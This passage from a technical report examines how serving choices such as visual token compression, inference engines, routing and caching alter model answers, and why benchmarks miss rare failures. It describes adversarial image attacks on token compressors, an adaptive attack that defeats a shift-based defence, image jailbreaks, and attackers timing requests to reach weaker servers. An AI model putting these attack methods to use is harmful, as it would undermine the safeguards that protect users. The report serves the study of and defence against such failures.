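| Result | About 50% | 3.24% | 15.7% |

Yan and colleagues exclude from the denominator any question that the attack spoils even without compression. In the invented example, they would divide 160 by 750 instead of 800, which raises the result from 20% to 21.3%. A change that small can't explain the difference between 3% and 16%. Their smaller limit on pixel changes should have lowered the score, so the choice of questions probably matters a lot. They also set a separate token budget for each benchmark and compressor, choosing the smallest that kept at least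 80% of clean accuracy. Their procedure for feeding the compressed tokens to the model was different too.

The results also depend on the model. On two newer models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, Li and colleagues found that the earlier attack scored between 11.61% and 41.57% with FastV, with pixel changes still limited to 4 levels. It beat their own attack on all three benchmarks for both models. The 3% on LLaVA is therefore no more typical of the attack than the 50%, and a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing the model, the questions and the limit on pixel changes.

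An attacker may not need access to the target model. Zhang and colleagues prepared images on one model and tested them on another, without knowing the second model's compressor settings. The average gap was 29.97%. This version of the attack is easier to notice because it makes much larger changes to part of the image, and accuracy without compression fell to between 81% and 89% of its clean value.

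### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to turn compression off, but this gives up the savings. Keeping more tokens reduces the problem, but the earlier attack still produced a gap of 0.29 on LLaVA when FastV kept half the tokens.

Zhang and colleagues tried to detect attacked images. One common method applies a mild change, such as blur or JPEG compression, and checks how much the vision encoder's representation of the image shifts. The shift was largely the same for attacked and clean images. Another method, which looks for a shift in the model's predictions, did about as well as guessing because the attack is designed to leave the model's answer unchanged when no image tokens are discarded.

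Another approach is to remove suspicious regions before the model processes the image. Removing the regions that the model ranked highest reduced the gap from 0.58 to 0.16, but clean accuracy under compression fell from 84% to 66%, because the high-ranked regions of a clean image are usually the ones the model depends on. Removing random regions lowered clean accuracy by only two points but left a gap of 0.47.

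The most effective defence in these studies makes the ranking harder to disturb. Li and colleagues make three copies of the image, shifted seven pixels sideways, down, and both, and rank the tokens in the original and each copy. They then line up the four rankings and keep the tokens with the best average rank. A traffic light is still important after the image moves by half a patch, but most tokens that the attack had promoted reached the top in only one version.

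On LLaVA with VisionZip, this lowered the failure rate of the attack from 18.22% to 3.39%. Average accuracy on clean images changed by about half a point at most. The vision encoder processes four images instead of one, but the language model does no extra work.

The four shifts are fixed and public, so an attacker can prepare for them. When the researchers optimised their attack against all four versions at once, the failure rate with the defence rose to 12.70%, compared with 17.04% for the same attack without the defence. The rate rose because the adapted attack changed which tokens the compressor kept, despite the defence. Under the original attack, the compressor kept at most 12% of the tokens it would have kept from the clean image. The defence raised this to 63–71%, depending on the budget, and the adapted attack lowered it to 7–35%. Testing only against the original attack would therefore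 make the defence look far stronger than it is. The researchers tested the defence with one model and one compressor.

### When compression helps

Zhang and colleagues conclude that compression fundamentally weakens robustness, but their results are mixed for an ordinary attack, which targets the uncompressed model and is designed without regard to the compressor. In 14 of the 27 settings, the model was more accurate on the attacked images with compression than without it. For example, FastV raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on attacked images from the MME benchmark from 20.5% to 32.7%. The compressor likely helped by discarding some of the tokens that carried the attack. The protection is weak, since most of the answers were still wrong.

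A compressor can also be designed to improve safety. Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, studied jailbreaks that use an image to try to get a model to answer a harmful request. At a middle layer of the language model, their method discards the visual tokens least connected to the text. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's average refusal rate on three collections of jailbreaks from 20.38% to 33.67%. Discarding the most connected tokens instead made the model less safe.

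Those results use the best layer for each collection, chosen on separate validation data. With one fixed layer, the refusal rate still rose from 19.00% to 30.50% on the SafeBench collection, but only from 33.65% to 35.58% on MM-SafetyBench. The method also lowered the model's score for reading text in images from 861 to 753.

Gu and colleagues tested ordinary FastV on the same jailbreaks. It raised the refusal rate from 8.49% to 29.81% on the HADES collection but lowered it from 19.00% to zero on SafeBench. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I am sorry", which can miss refusals worded differently. However, a separate measure of harmless answers on SafeBench also fell, from 20.25% to 3.5%. FastV's refusal rate averaged 22.68% over all three collections, slightly higher than the uncompressed model's.

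## Why ordinary testing misses these failures

Researchers found the compression failures by running the same images with compression on and off. But companies usually test a new version of a model in a live service by comparing its average score with the previous version's on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. They then release the new version to a small group of users and watch for problems. Anthropic did both, along with safety evaluations and spot checks. Some of its users still got worse answers for weeks in 2025, and again in 2026, before engineers found out why, according to the company's published accounts of the incidents.

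### August and September 2025

On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. Ordinary short requests got worse answers there. Users complained in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

On 25 August, a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips began to corrupt output. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

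At about the same time (the account gives both 25 and 26 August), Anthropic released new code for choosing tokens, partly to fix an old problem. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they had added a workaround. The model computed probabilities in bf16, but the compiler ran some operations in 32 bits, which suits the chip better. As a result, operations that should have given the same most probable token sometimes gave different ones.

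As a simplified example of how a token can disappear this way, suppose one step computes the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.4007. Another step keeps only the tokens that reach this value, but it reads the bf16 copy, where the top token's probability is rounded to about 0.4004. This is below the threshold, so the engine discards the most likely token.

The new code dealt with this mismatch, so the engineers removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the approximate top-k routine, the fast search for the most probable tokens. At certain batch sizes and model configurations, the routine returned completely wrong results. It could even miss the most probable token, which an approximate search should always find.

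On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. Complaints spiked that day, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

Anthropic rolled back the corrupting setting on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September. It also removed the new token-selection code from Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. After noticing user reports that fitted the same fault in Claude Opus 3, it removed the code from that model on 12 September. Engineers could not reproduce the top-k fault on Sonnet 4, but they removed the code there too. They then switched from approximate to exact search. Exact search had once been too slow, but they found during the investigation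 that it no longer caused a large slowdown.

### March and April 2026

The later incident involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which edits files and runs programs over a long conversation. The model writes out its reasoning as it works, and the software normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer back to it.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change of 26 March 2026 intended to make old sessions cheaper to resume. The service uses prefix caching while a user is active, but after a period of inactivity it deletes the stored computation to make room, so the next message forces it to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returns after an hour to a conversation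 of 900,000 tokens. Engineers decided that the software should clear the old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour, so that there would be less to process.

Because of a bug, the software cleared Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a follow-up message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive, and noticed odd choices of tools. The deletions also prevented the service from reusing stored computation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

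The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and automated verification, as well as everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One concerned message queues and ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

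Two other changes added to the complaints that spring. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which turned out to lower the score on one evaluation by 3%.

The caching bug was in the product around the model, and the inference engine worked normally. The model did receive a different input, since part of the conversation was missing. But a user could send the same messages to the same model and get good help in a fresh session and poor help in a resumed one, with nothing on the screen to explain the difference.

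### The tests ran in another configuration

A test can reveal a fault only if some of its requests reach the faulty configuration. Test requests had to pass through the live service's own routing to reveal the routing error. Sending any number of them directly to a correctly configured server would have found nothing wrong. Likewise, the invented company at the beginning would still have missed its fault if it had run two million dangerous prompts on the same test machine instead of 2,000.

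The top-k fault depended on batch size, so an engineer who sent a failing prompt again on its own could easily get a normal answer. Anthropic's engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the fault on a TPU but gave correct results on a CPU, where a programmer might well have tested it.

Testing did not include the hour-long pause that triggered the failure in the 2026 incident. Automated tests normally run as fast as they can, and test writers have little reason to leave a session idle and then resume it. Anthropic's staff do leave sessions open, but many were using versions of Claude Code with features the public did not have. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

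OpenAI had a similar problem with Codex, its programming assistant. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation that began with user complaints, although the team had seen no sign of trouble in its own use or in the main product statistics. OpenAI moved all its employees to the setup that customers used. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off for some users, and began removing 80 more. Each flag adds to the number of software versions that tests may miss.

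The investigation found no single large cause, but it did find that evaluations ran slightly worse on some of the older hardware, which OpenAI withdrew. It also missed at least one fault, which occurred only in the release builds of Codex, the versions packaged for the public. John Zachary Fitch, an outside user, found that these builds removed settings that other programs use to find their libraries, which could make those programs run very slowly. The first affected version came out on 1 October 2025. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. The fault affected the programs that Codex ran and not the model's own computation, but it too escaped notice because a developer working from an ordinary development build would not have had it.

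### Averages dilute a rare failure

Running the tests on the live service only partly solves the problem, because most test requests will reach healthy servers. Suppose 0.8% of requests reach a faulty server, as in the 2025 incident, and that server lowers accuracy from 80% to 40%. The accuracy figures are illustrative, because Anthropic did not publish the actual loss. Average accuracy becomes 0.992 × 80% + 0.008 × 40% = 79.68%, a fall of 0.32 percentage points.

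To find out whether accuracy has fallen, a team could score one set of prompts before the fault and a different set of the same size afterwards. Statisticians call each set an arm, and the comparison is unpaired because the two arms contain different prompts. Suppose the team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, which is called 80% power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the sample size. For an unpaired test with one answer per prompt, it becomes

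n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂) ÷ d²

Here n is the number of prompts per arm, d is the fall in accuracy, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of a single score in each arm. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to 80% power. If each answer scores 1 or 0 and accuracy is p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 80% accuracy and almost the same at 79.68%. The team therefore needs about 7.85 × 0.32 ÷ 0.0032², or 245,000 prompts per arm.

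The table repeats the calculation for other shares of affected requests, using the same invented loss of accuracy. On Amazon's cloud platform, which also offers Claude, the routing error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

| Requests that reach a faulty server | Fall in average accuracy | Prompts needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (peak on Amazon's platform) | 0.07 points | 4.8 million |
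| 0.8% (Anthropic's own service at first) | 0.32 points | 245,000 |
| 16% (worst hour) | 6.4 points | 680 |
| 100% (only faulty servers tested) | 40 points | 20 |

The fault is equally severe in every row. A team that sends all its prompts to the affected servers needs about 20 prompts to detect it, but it has to suspect those servers first.

Most benchmarks are far too small to detect a 0.32-point drop in accuracy. In a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, about eight would reach a faulty server, and about three of those would change from right to wrong. An unpaired test would raise an alarm 5.4% of the time, compared with 5% for a service with no fault. HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, has 164 questions, and in about one run in four, none of them would reach a faulty server.

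*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends making this kind of calculation before running a test. A test's minimum detectable effect is the smallest difference it can reliably distinguish from noise. With 1,000 prompts per arm and 80% accuracy, it is about 5 points, nearly 16 times the fall in the example.

Published statistics can dilute these failures too. In October 2026, OpenAI was investigating a problem with one of its models. Its status page, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), said that its availability figures are totals across all customers, models and types of error, and that an individual customer's experience may differ. The figures record whether the service responds, so they could look good even if its answers were poor.

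### Scores vary for other reasons

The sample-size calculation assumes that chance is the only other thing that moves the score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of chance. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because the benchmark's questions are only one of many equally suitable sets. With both kinds of noise, an unpaired comparison for a model that solves half of HumanEval's problems needs a gap of about 11 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Using the same questions in both arms and averaging many answers to each reduces this to between 2 and 4 points, which is still several times the 0.32 points in the example.

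Even on a benchmark of a few thousand questions, a 2-point gap is often no larger than sampling noise, according to *evalci* (2026).

The machines that run the test also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment in which the same Claude model ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks completed by typing commands on a computer, under six limits on resources such as memory. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Some of the difference came from tasks that crashed when they briefly exceeded their allowance, and some from solutions that only worked with plenty of memory. In a similar experiment on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

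These experiments varied the test machine on which the model worked, but not the servers that ran the model. An engineer who sees a score fall by one point can't easily tell whether the cause is the servers, the test machine or chance. If scores often fall by a point and recover the next day, the engineer will probably learn to ignore these drops, including the few that have a real cause. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations in 2025, and it has since developed tests that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones.

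### Models recover from isolated errors

A fault can damage an answer without changing its score. If a Thai word appears halfway through the solution to a maths problem but the model still reaches the right answer, a program that checks only the final number will award full marks. Anthropic cites this ability to recover as one reason its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) tested how well three open models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights tolerate single errors. Each trial flipped one bit in the computation, as a stray particle can do in a chip. The models' average score on HumanEval fell only from 42.4% to 42.0% when the flip happened at a random step after the first token, but it fell to 38.5% when the flip happened while the model was computing the first token.

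Many errors disappear within the model. Later layers combine a damaged number with many undamaged ones, and if the top-scoring token stays the same, the text usually continues as before. An error in the last few layers is less likely to disappear, and Huang and colleagues found that it did more harm. Their figure for errors at random steps probably overstates the models' robustness somewhat, because the experiment allowed 512 tokens per answer and some of the errors fell after a short program had already ended.

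Persistent errors do more damage than one-time errors. When the researchers altered a stored weight before the model read the prompt, so that the error lasted for the whole answer, the HumanEval score fell to 38.2%. A one-time error in the computation at the same stage lowered it to 40.2%. One of the models also sometimes switched from English to Chinese, which a reader would notice immediately but an accuracy score might not reflect.

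The caching bug in Claude Code was similarly persistent, since the model lost more of its reasoning with every turn. The bug would have done little harm in a test that ended after one or two turns.

### Observation can change the configuration

The top-k fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic does not explain exactly why, but one possible reason is that printing an intermediate result may stop the compiler from merging the steps on either side of it, which can change the rounding. The engineer is then examining a slightly different program, which may not have the fault.

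A workaround can also hide a fault. Until August 2025, tests of token selection could pass because the workaround was still in place. Those results were correct for the service at the time, but they no longer applied once engineers removed the workaround. A test result therefore applies to the particular combination of software tested, and a change that seems to simplify the system can invalidate it.

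Some common ways of making a test less noisy can also make it less representative of how customers use the model. Anthropic points out that running evaluations on dedicated hardware protects them from fluctuating traffic. Scores become steadier, but the test no longer covers the busy, mixed servers that customers use. Evaluators also often set the temperature to zero so that the model repeats its answers. Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. It can also make the average score less certain. In his example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies across questions, spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, chances above one half become 1 and the rest become 0. This triples the part of the variance that repeated answers cannot reduce, from 1/12 to 1/4.

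### User reports conflict, and the evidence is private

Users noticed both incidents, but their reports were hard to interpret. On 29 August 2025 many people suddenly had trouble with Claude while others saw nothing unusual. Both groups were reporting accurately, but their requests had reached different servers. Suppose someone posts a prompt that failed and five other people try it. If each request has a 0.8% chance of reaching a faulty server, there is a 96% chance that all five reach healthy ones. If each request has a 16% chance, there is still a 42% chance that all five do. Five successful attempts are therefore only weak evidence against the complaint, although they may seem to refute it.

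Simultaneous faults made the failures harder to diagnose. In 2025, the three faults caused different symptoms, at different rates, on different platforms. In 2026, complaints began in early March, weeks before the caching change, so the first reports about forgetfulness arrived among existing complaints about other things. In both cases the pattern looked like a general decline, which people also tend to report when nothing has changed. InfoQ cites coverage in *Fortune* in which some users said they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's initial response, which had implied that nothing was wrong.

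To settle such a dispute, an engineer needs to rerun the failing prompts in another configuration, but privacy rules often prevent this. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read users' conversations, particularly ones that users have not submitted as feedback. The restriction protects people who may have typed medical details or trade secrets, but it also means that engineers can't see most of the failing prompts.

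A prompt is also of limited use without a record of how the service processed it. OpenAI redesigned the feedback command in Codex so its engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that handled it. Tibo credits this change with letting the team sort through more than 100 reports a day. Reports of answers that changed language mid-sentence led the team to a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

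### Do failures this rare matter?

Some failures that are too rare to move an average also do too little harm to justify the effort of finding them. The 2025 routing error affected fewer than 4 in a million requests on Google's cloud platform. If the errors were spread at random, a customer who sent 1,000 requests had less than a 0.4% chance of encountering any.

But the same small change in the average can reflect very different distributions of harm. A fall of 0.32 points could mean that every request became very slightly less likely to succeed, which no user would notice, or that 0.8% of requests became half as likely to succeed.

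The share of requests affected also understates the share of people affected. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server and the service routes each request independently, a person who sends 50 requests has a 33% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once. In the incident, the rate rose well above 0.8% for a time, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

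Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. Suppose conversations have 50 messages and, again, 0.8% of messages are misrouted. If each message were routed independently, only about one conversation in 20,000 would have five or more misrouted messages. If whole conversations stayed on one server, one in 125 would have all 50 misrouted. At the invented accuracies of 80% and 40%, the user in that conversation would get about 30 wrong answers instead of 10. Real routing was somewhere between these extremes, since follow-ups were likely but not certain to reach the same server.

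A condition that seems rare to a developer may also be normal for some users. Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case", but according to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*, the programmer Simon Willison had 11 Claude Code sessions open when he read the company's account, and he spends more time in old sessions than in new ones. For users like him, the bug affected most of the working day.

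The harm a failure causes also depends on whether anyone is watching. A user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that someone at the keyboard can notice and correct poor work, while in an automated pipeline the mistake may not surface until several tasks later.

Finally, a failure may be rare only because ordinary users seldom meet the conditions for it. Someone who knows those conditions can create them on purpose, for example by waiting an hour if the model behaves differently after an hour's pause, or by sending only images from which a compressor discards the wrong part. If the failure is an answer to a dangerous request, one success may be enough to cause harm.

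## Listing the configurations in service and choosing which to test

To test every configuration that answers users' requests, an engineer first has to list them and record the value of every setting in each.

### A filled-in inventory

The invented service below answers questions about text and photographs. Its overflow servers take requests when the main servers are busy.

| | Main servers | Overflow servers |
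|---|---|---|
| Engine and version | vLLM 0.23.0, build 412 | vLLM 0.23.0, build 407 |
| Weights file | Release 7, fingerprint 9f3c… | Release 7 converted to 8 bits, fingerprint 41be… |
| Precision | Weights, calculations and cache in bf16 | Weights and cache in 8 bits, calculations in bf16 |
| Hardware | Two NVIDIA H100s | One NVIDIA L40 |
| Batching | Up to 64 requests | Up to 32 requests |
| Caches | Prefix caching on, cleared after an hour | Prefix caching on, cleared after ten minutes |
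| Image compression | Keeps 50% of tokens | Keeps 20% of tokens |
| Prompt template | Version 12 | Version 12, and the engine adds an opening token |
| Decoding defaults | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.99, no repetition penalty | The same |
| Routing | All requests while the queue is under 200 | New conversations when the queue is longer, which then stay here |
| Changes with load | Keeps only 25% of image tokens above 80% load | None |

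Customers see one model name, but this service has three configurations. The main servers account for two of them because they compress images more in heavy traffic, and the overflow servers are the third. Suppose the main servers handle 90% of all requests during normal traffic and 7% during heavy traffic, and the overflow servers handle the remaining 3%.

Each entry needs a fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the file's contents, because two files with the same name may be different conversions. It also needs a separate precision value for each part of the system. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which someone converted a model to 8-bit integers but ran it in an engine set to bf16, and the output was wrong.

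The table should record the values that the running engine uses, because most of them are missing from the settings file. *How Developers Configure LLM Inference* (Zine, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,398 open-source projects. vLLM had 177 documented options, but the median project set only four at a time and left the rest at their defaults, which can change when the engine is upgraded. Some explicit settings are also incomplete. In projects that used Hugging Face's transformers library, 17% of the values given for the number format were "auto", which leaves the choice to the software.

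Each kind of entry has caused bugs in practice. Of the 929 bugs Liu and colleagues classified, 138 came from code that did not work properly on a particular hardware platform, 105 from mishandled settings or combinations of settings, 98 from incompatible versions and 39 from handling several requests at once. Most of the 929 were crashes, so these counts do not measure how often engines give wrong answers without an error message.

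A company that rents a model through another firm's service can't see most of these settings. Pape and colleagues recommend that it record the provider, the exact model name, the date, every parameter sent and any version code returned with the answer. If a router distributes requests among several providers, the record should also show which provider handled each request and whether the router retried it elsewhere. The provider may change hidden settings at any time, so important tests need repeating.

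### The same weights in six engines

Pape and colleagues measured how much the inference engine alone can change a model's results. They ran five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with the transformers library as the reference. Four benchmarks covered school maths, difficult science questions, factual knowledge and programming. They kept everything else the same, including the 16-bit weights, the GPU, the prompts and greedy decoding. They sent one request at a time, so batching could not affect the results, and averaged over twelve random seeds.

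These are the percentages of school maths problems that three of the models solved.

| Engine | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 90.83 | 84.23 | 78.47 |
| llama.cpp | 90.45 | 84.15 | 78.24 |
| LMDeploy | 90.45 | 84.53 | 73.54 |
| Ollama | 90.75 | 74.30 | 61.87 |
| SGLang | 90.45 | 84.23 | 78.24 |
| vLLM | 90.47 | 83.85 | 78.32 |

The DeepSeek model's scores vary by 16.6 percentage points across inference engines, the widest range in the study. Qwen3 4B's scores vary by less than half a point across the same engines, so an engine that is safe for one model may be a poor choice for another.

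More individual answers changed than the difference in scores shows. For the DeepSeek model, Ollama's final answer differed from the reference on 361 of the 1,319 maths problems (27.37%). The number of correct answers fell by only 219, because some wrong answers became right and others changed to different wrong answers.

The engine also affected safety. JailbreakBench measures how often adversarial prompts get a model to comply with harmful requests. The success rate against the DeepSeek model was 51.8% in vLLM and varied by 8.9 points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks in every engine, with a success rate of 2% in vLLM. A model that complies about half the time may be close to the boundary between complying and refusing on many prompts, so that a small change alters its response, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

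On a different NVIDIA GPU, the DeepSeek model's school maths scores still varied by 17.2 points between engines, and using random sampling at temperature 0.7 instead of greedy decoding left that range nearly unchanged. With batches of four, the range was 4.55 points, but that test excluded llama.cpp and Ollama, the engine with the lowest score. The study did not simulate a busy service, where changing batches could add further variation.

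### Wrong defaults and numerical effects

Pape and colleagues traced the largest differences to defaults that a user can correct. Many models expect a special token that marks the beginning of the text. The researchers had prepared the prompts with each model's template, but Ollama added this token anyway, even in a mode meant to leave the prompt unchanged. LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template doesn't use such a token.

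Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1. A common form of this penalty divides a token's logit by 1.1 if the token has already appeared and its logit is positive. If the digit 7 has a logit of 12.5 and occurred earlier in the solution, its logit falls to about 11.4. This drop is about 18 times the gap between neighbouring bf16 values of this size. The penalty is especially harmful in maths, where a solution has to keep repeating the numbers in the question.

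The researchers then changed one thing at a time and measured accuracy on school maths again.

| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the extra token in Ollama | +8.34 points | +7.35 points |
| Turn off the repetition penalty in Ollama | +1.67 points | +11.67 points |
| Remove the extra token in LMDeploy | Not applicable | +4.70 points |
| Largest effect of any numerical change | 1.06 points | 0.47 points |

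The numerical changes included turning off prefix caching, changing how an engine breaks ties, and turning off CUDA graphs, which replay a recorded series of GPU operations to save time. Their effects were larger on the 198 science questions, where they reached 3.54 points, or seven questions. The changes didn't consistently raise or lower scores. LMDeploy, for instance, chose arbitrarily between tokens with exactly equal logits. Making it follow PyTorch's rule, which always picks the token that comes first in the vocabulary, lowered the DeepSeek model's science score by seven questions, although neither rule is more correct.

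Defaults can also interact. For the DeepSeek model in Ollama, the gains from the two corrections add up to 19 points, but the gap to the reference was only 16.6. Either the gains overlap or the engine would score higher than the reference with both applied. It is unclear which, because results are reported only for each correction separately.

An engineer should align the defaults of two engines before comparing them, since a difference in penalties could otherwise hide the other differences. The engineer has to compare the tokens that reach the model as well as the text sent to each engine.

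Programming mistakes can have large effects too. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 70 resolved problems in vLLM and SGLang that had degraded output without an error message. Only about 19% were purely numerical. The rest were mistakes in the engine's general code, in its version of a particular model or in its kernels. One vLLM mistake lowered Gemma 3's accuracy on a reasoning benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong places.

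Published scores are often little help in checking an engine because the papers leave out how the model was run. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and identified 9,018 whose authors had run openly available text models themselves.

- Of the 2,257 papers that offered no code, 820 (36%) named the engine.
- Another 460 linked to a GitHub repository that was deleted or had no code in it, and 180 of these papers (39%) named the engine.
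- Of all 6,098 GitHub repositories, 3,860 (63%) had a file listing the software needed to run the code. Such a file may not specify versions, so the share that a reader could reproduce exactly is probably lower.

### Covering combinations of settings

If a service has only three configurations, a team can test all of them. But the number of configurations grows quickly when settings vary independently, for example when a company switches features on for different groups of users. Eight on/off settings give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and each would need a full set of test prompts.

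A covering array is a much shorter list of runs that still includes every combination of values for any small group of settings. An array that covers pairs includes all four on/off combinations of any two settings, and it needs only six runs for eight settings.

| Run | Batching | Prefix caching | Compilation | 8-bit weights | Approximate top-k | Image compression | Two GPUs | Repetition penalty |
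|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | on | on | on | on | off | off |
| 3 | on | on | on | off | off | off | on | on |
| 4 | on | off | off | on | on | off | on | on |
| 5 | off | on | off | on | off | on | on | off |
| 6 | off | off | on | off | on | on | off | on |

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes how to build this array. Every setting is off in run 1. Each setting is on in three of the other five runs, and no two settings use the same three. Any two groups of three out of five overlap, so every pair of settings is on together at least once. Since the groups differ, each setting in a pair is also on at least once while the other is off.

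The same survey gives the smallest number of runs for larger groups of settings.

| Combinations covered, with eight on/off settings | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 6 |
| Every triple | 12 |
| Every group of four | 24 |
| Every group of five | Between 48 and 52 |
| Every group of six | 85 |
| All eight | 256 |

Covering every pair requires few extra runs as settings are added. By the survey's formula, ten runs can cover every pair for up to 126 on/off settings. Ten runs would therefore cover every pair of the more than 60 feature flags that OpenAI removed from Codex, which allow over a billion billion combinations.

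Real settings often have more than two values, and some combinations are impossible. A model may be too large for one GPU unless its weights are quantized, for example. In *Pimp My LLM*, Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy (2026) listed the text-generation options in the transformers library and the rules for combining them, which left about 9.37 trillion valid configurations. Two standard algorithms each covered every valid pair of values, one with 77 configurations and the other with 81. The researchers used these lists to study energy use, speed and accuracy on programming problems, so their results do not show how many hidden faults such a list would find.

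### How many settings does a failure involve?

Covering arrays work well if most failures depend on only a few settings. The main evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each failure in several kinds of software. For medical devices, testing all pairs would have caught 97% of the 109 faults they could analyse, and the most complicated required four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of failures, and none required more than six. In 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, no failure required more than four.

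NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing only pairs of settings is not enough and recommends covering groups of four to six. It adds that even this does not guarantee finding every defect.

*Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017) describes a later experiment in which researchers tested every configuration of JHipster, a tool for building web applications. Over a third of the more than 26,000 configurations failed, but only six faults were responsible, and a sample of 126 configurations was enough to find all six.

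None of these studies examined an inference engine, so nobody knows whether a limit of six holds for language models. The counts may also be too low for ordinary software, because researchers can count the conditions only when a report explains the failure, and 233 of the 342 medical recalls did not give enough detail. Complicated failures are probably the hardest to explain, and so the most likely to be missing from the counts.

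Language models also differ from this software in ways that make covering arrays less reliable.

- The prompt matters as well as the settings. A rounding failure needs both the right configuration and a near-tie, so a run can include the faulty combination and still find nothing if its prompts are unsuitable. Each run therefore needs many prompts.
- Some settings are numbers. Kuhn and colleagues suggest dividing such values into groups that should behave alike and testing one from each. But in the experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batches of 8 and 16 changed many results while batches of 32 changed none, so "large batches" would have been a misleading group.
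- Timing and order can matter. The Claude Code caching bug appeared only after an hour's pause, and no combination of settings reproduces a pause. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events.

Anthropic's top-k fault appeared only when at least three conditions held at once: the approximate search, certain batch sizes and certain model configurations. Tests covering every pair of settings could have missed it.

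### Choosing by traffic, harm and load

Pett, Krieter and colleagues (2024) point out that standard methods for building covering arrays treat all combinations alike. The resulting arrays can therefore include combinations that no customer uses and leave out the most common one. For example, no run in the six-run array combines batching, image compression and two GPUs, but the main servers in the inventory use that combination for 97% of requests. The served configurations should therefore be tested in addition to the array.

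Choosing by traffic share finds the problems that affect most requests, but it leaves few tests for rare configurations. If the invented company divides 1,000 test prompts in proportion to traffic, only 30 go to the overflow servers. If a fault there spoils one answer in 100, those 30 prompts have a 26% chance of revealing it.

Potential harm is a better reason than traffic to test the overflow servers heavily. They discard 80% of the image tokens, so a customer who photographs a medicine label to ask about the dose might get a wrong answer. Traffic share is also a poor guide to the risk from attackers, who can wait for a busy time to reach the overflow servers. An engineer can rank the configurations by asking what users do with them, how much harm a wrong answer could do and whether anyone would notice the mistake. These judgements are rough, and a team can easily overlook a danger.

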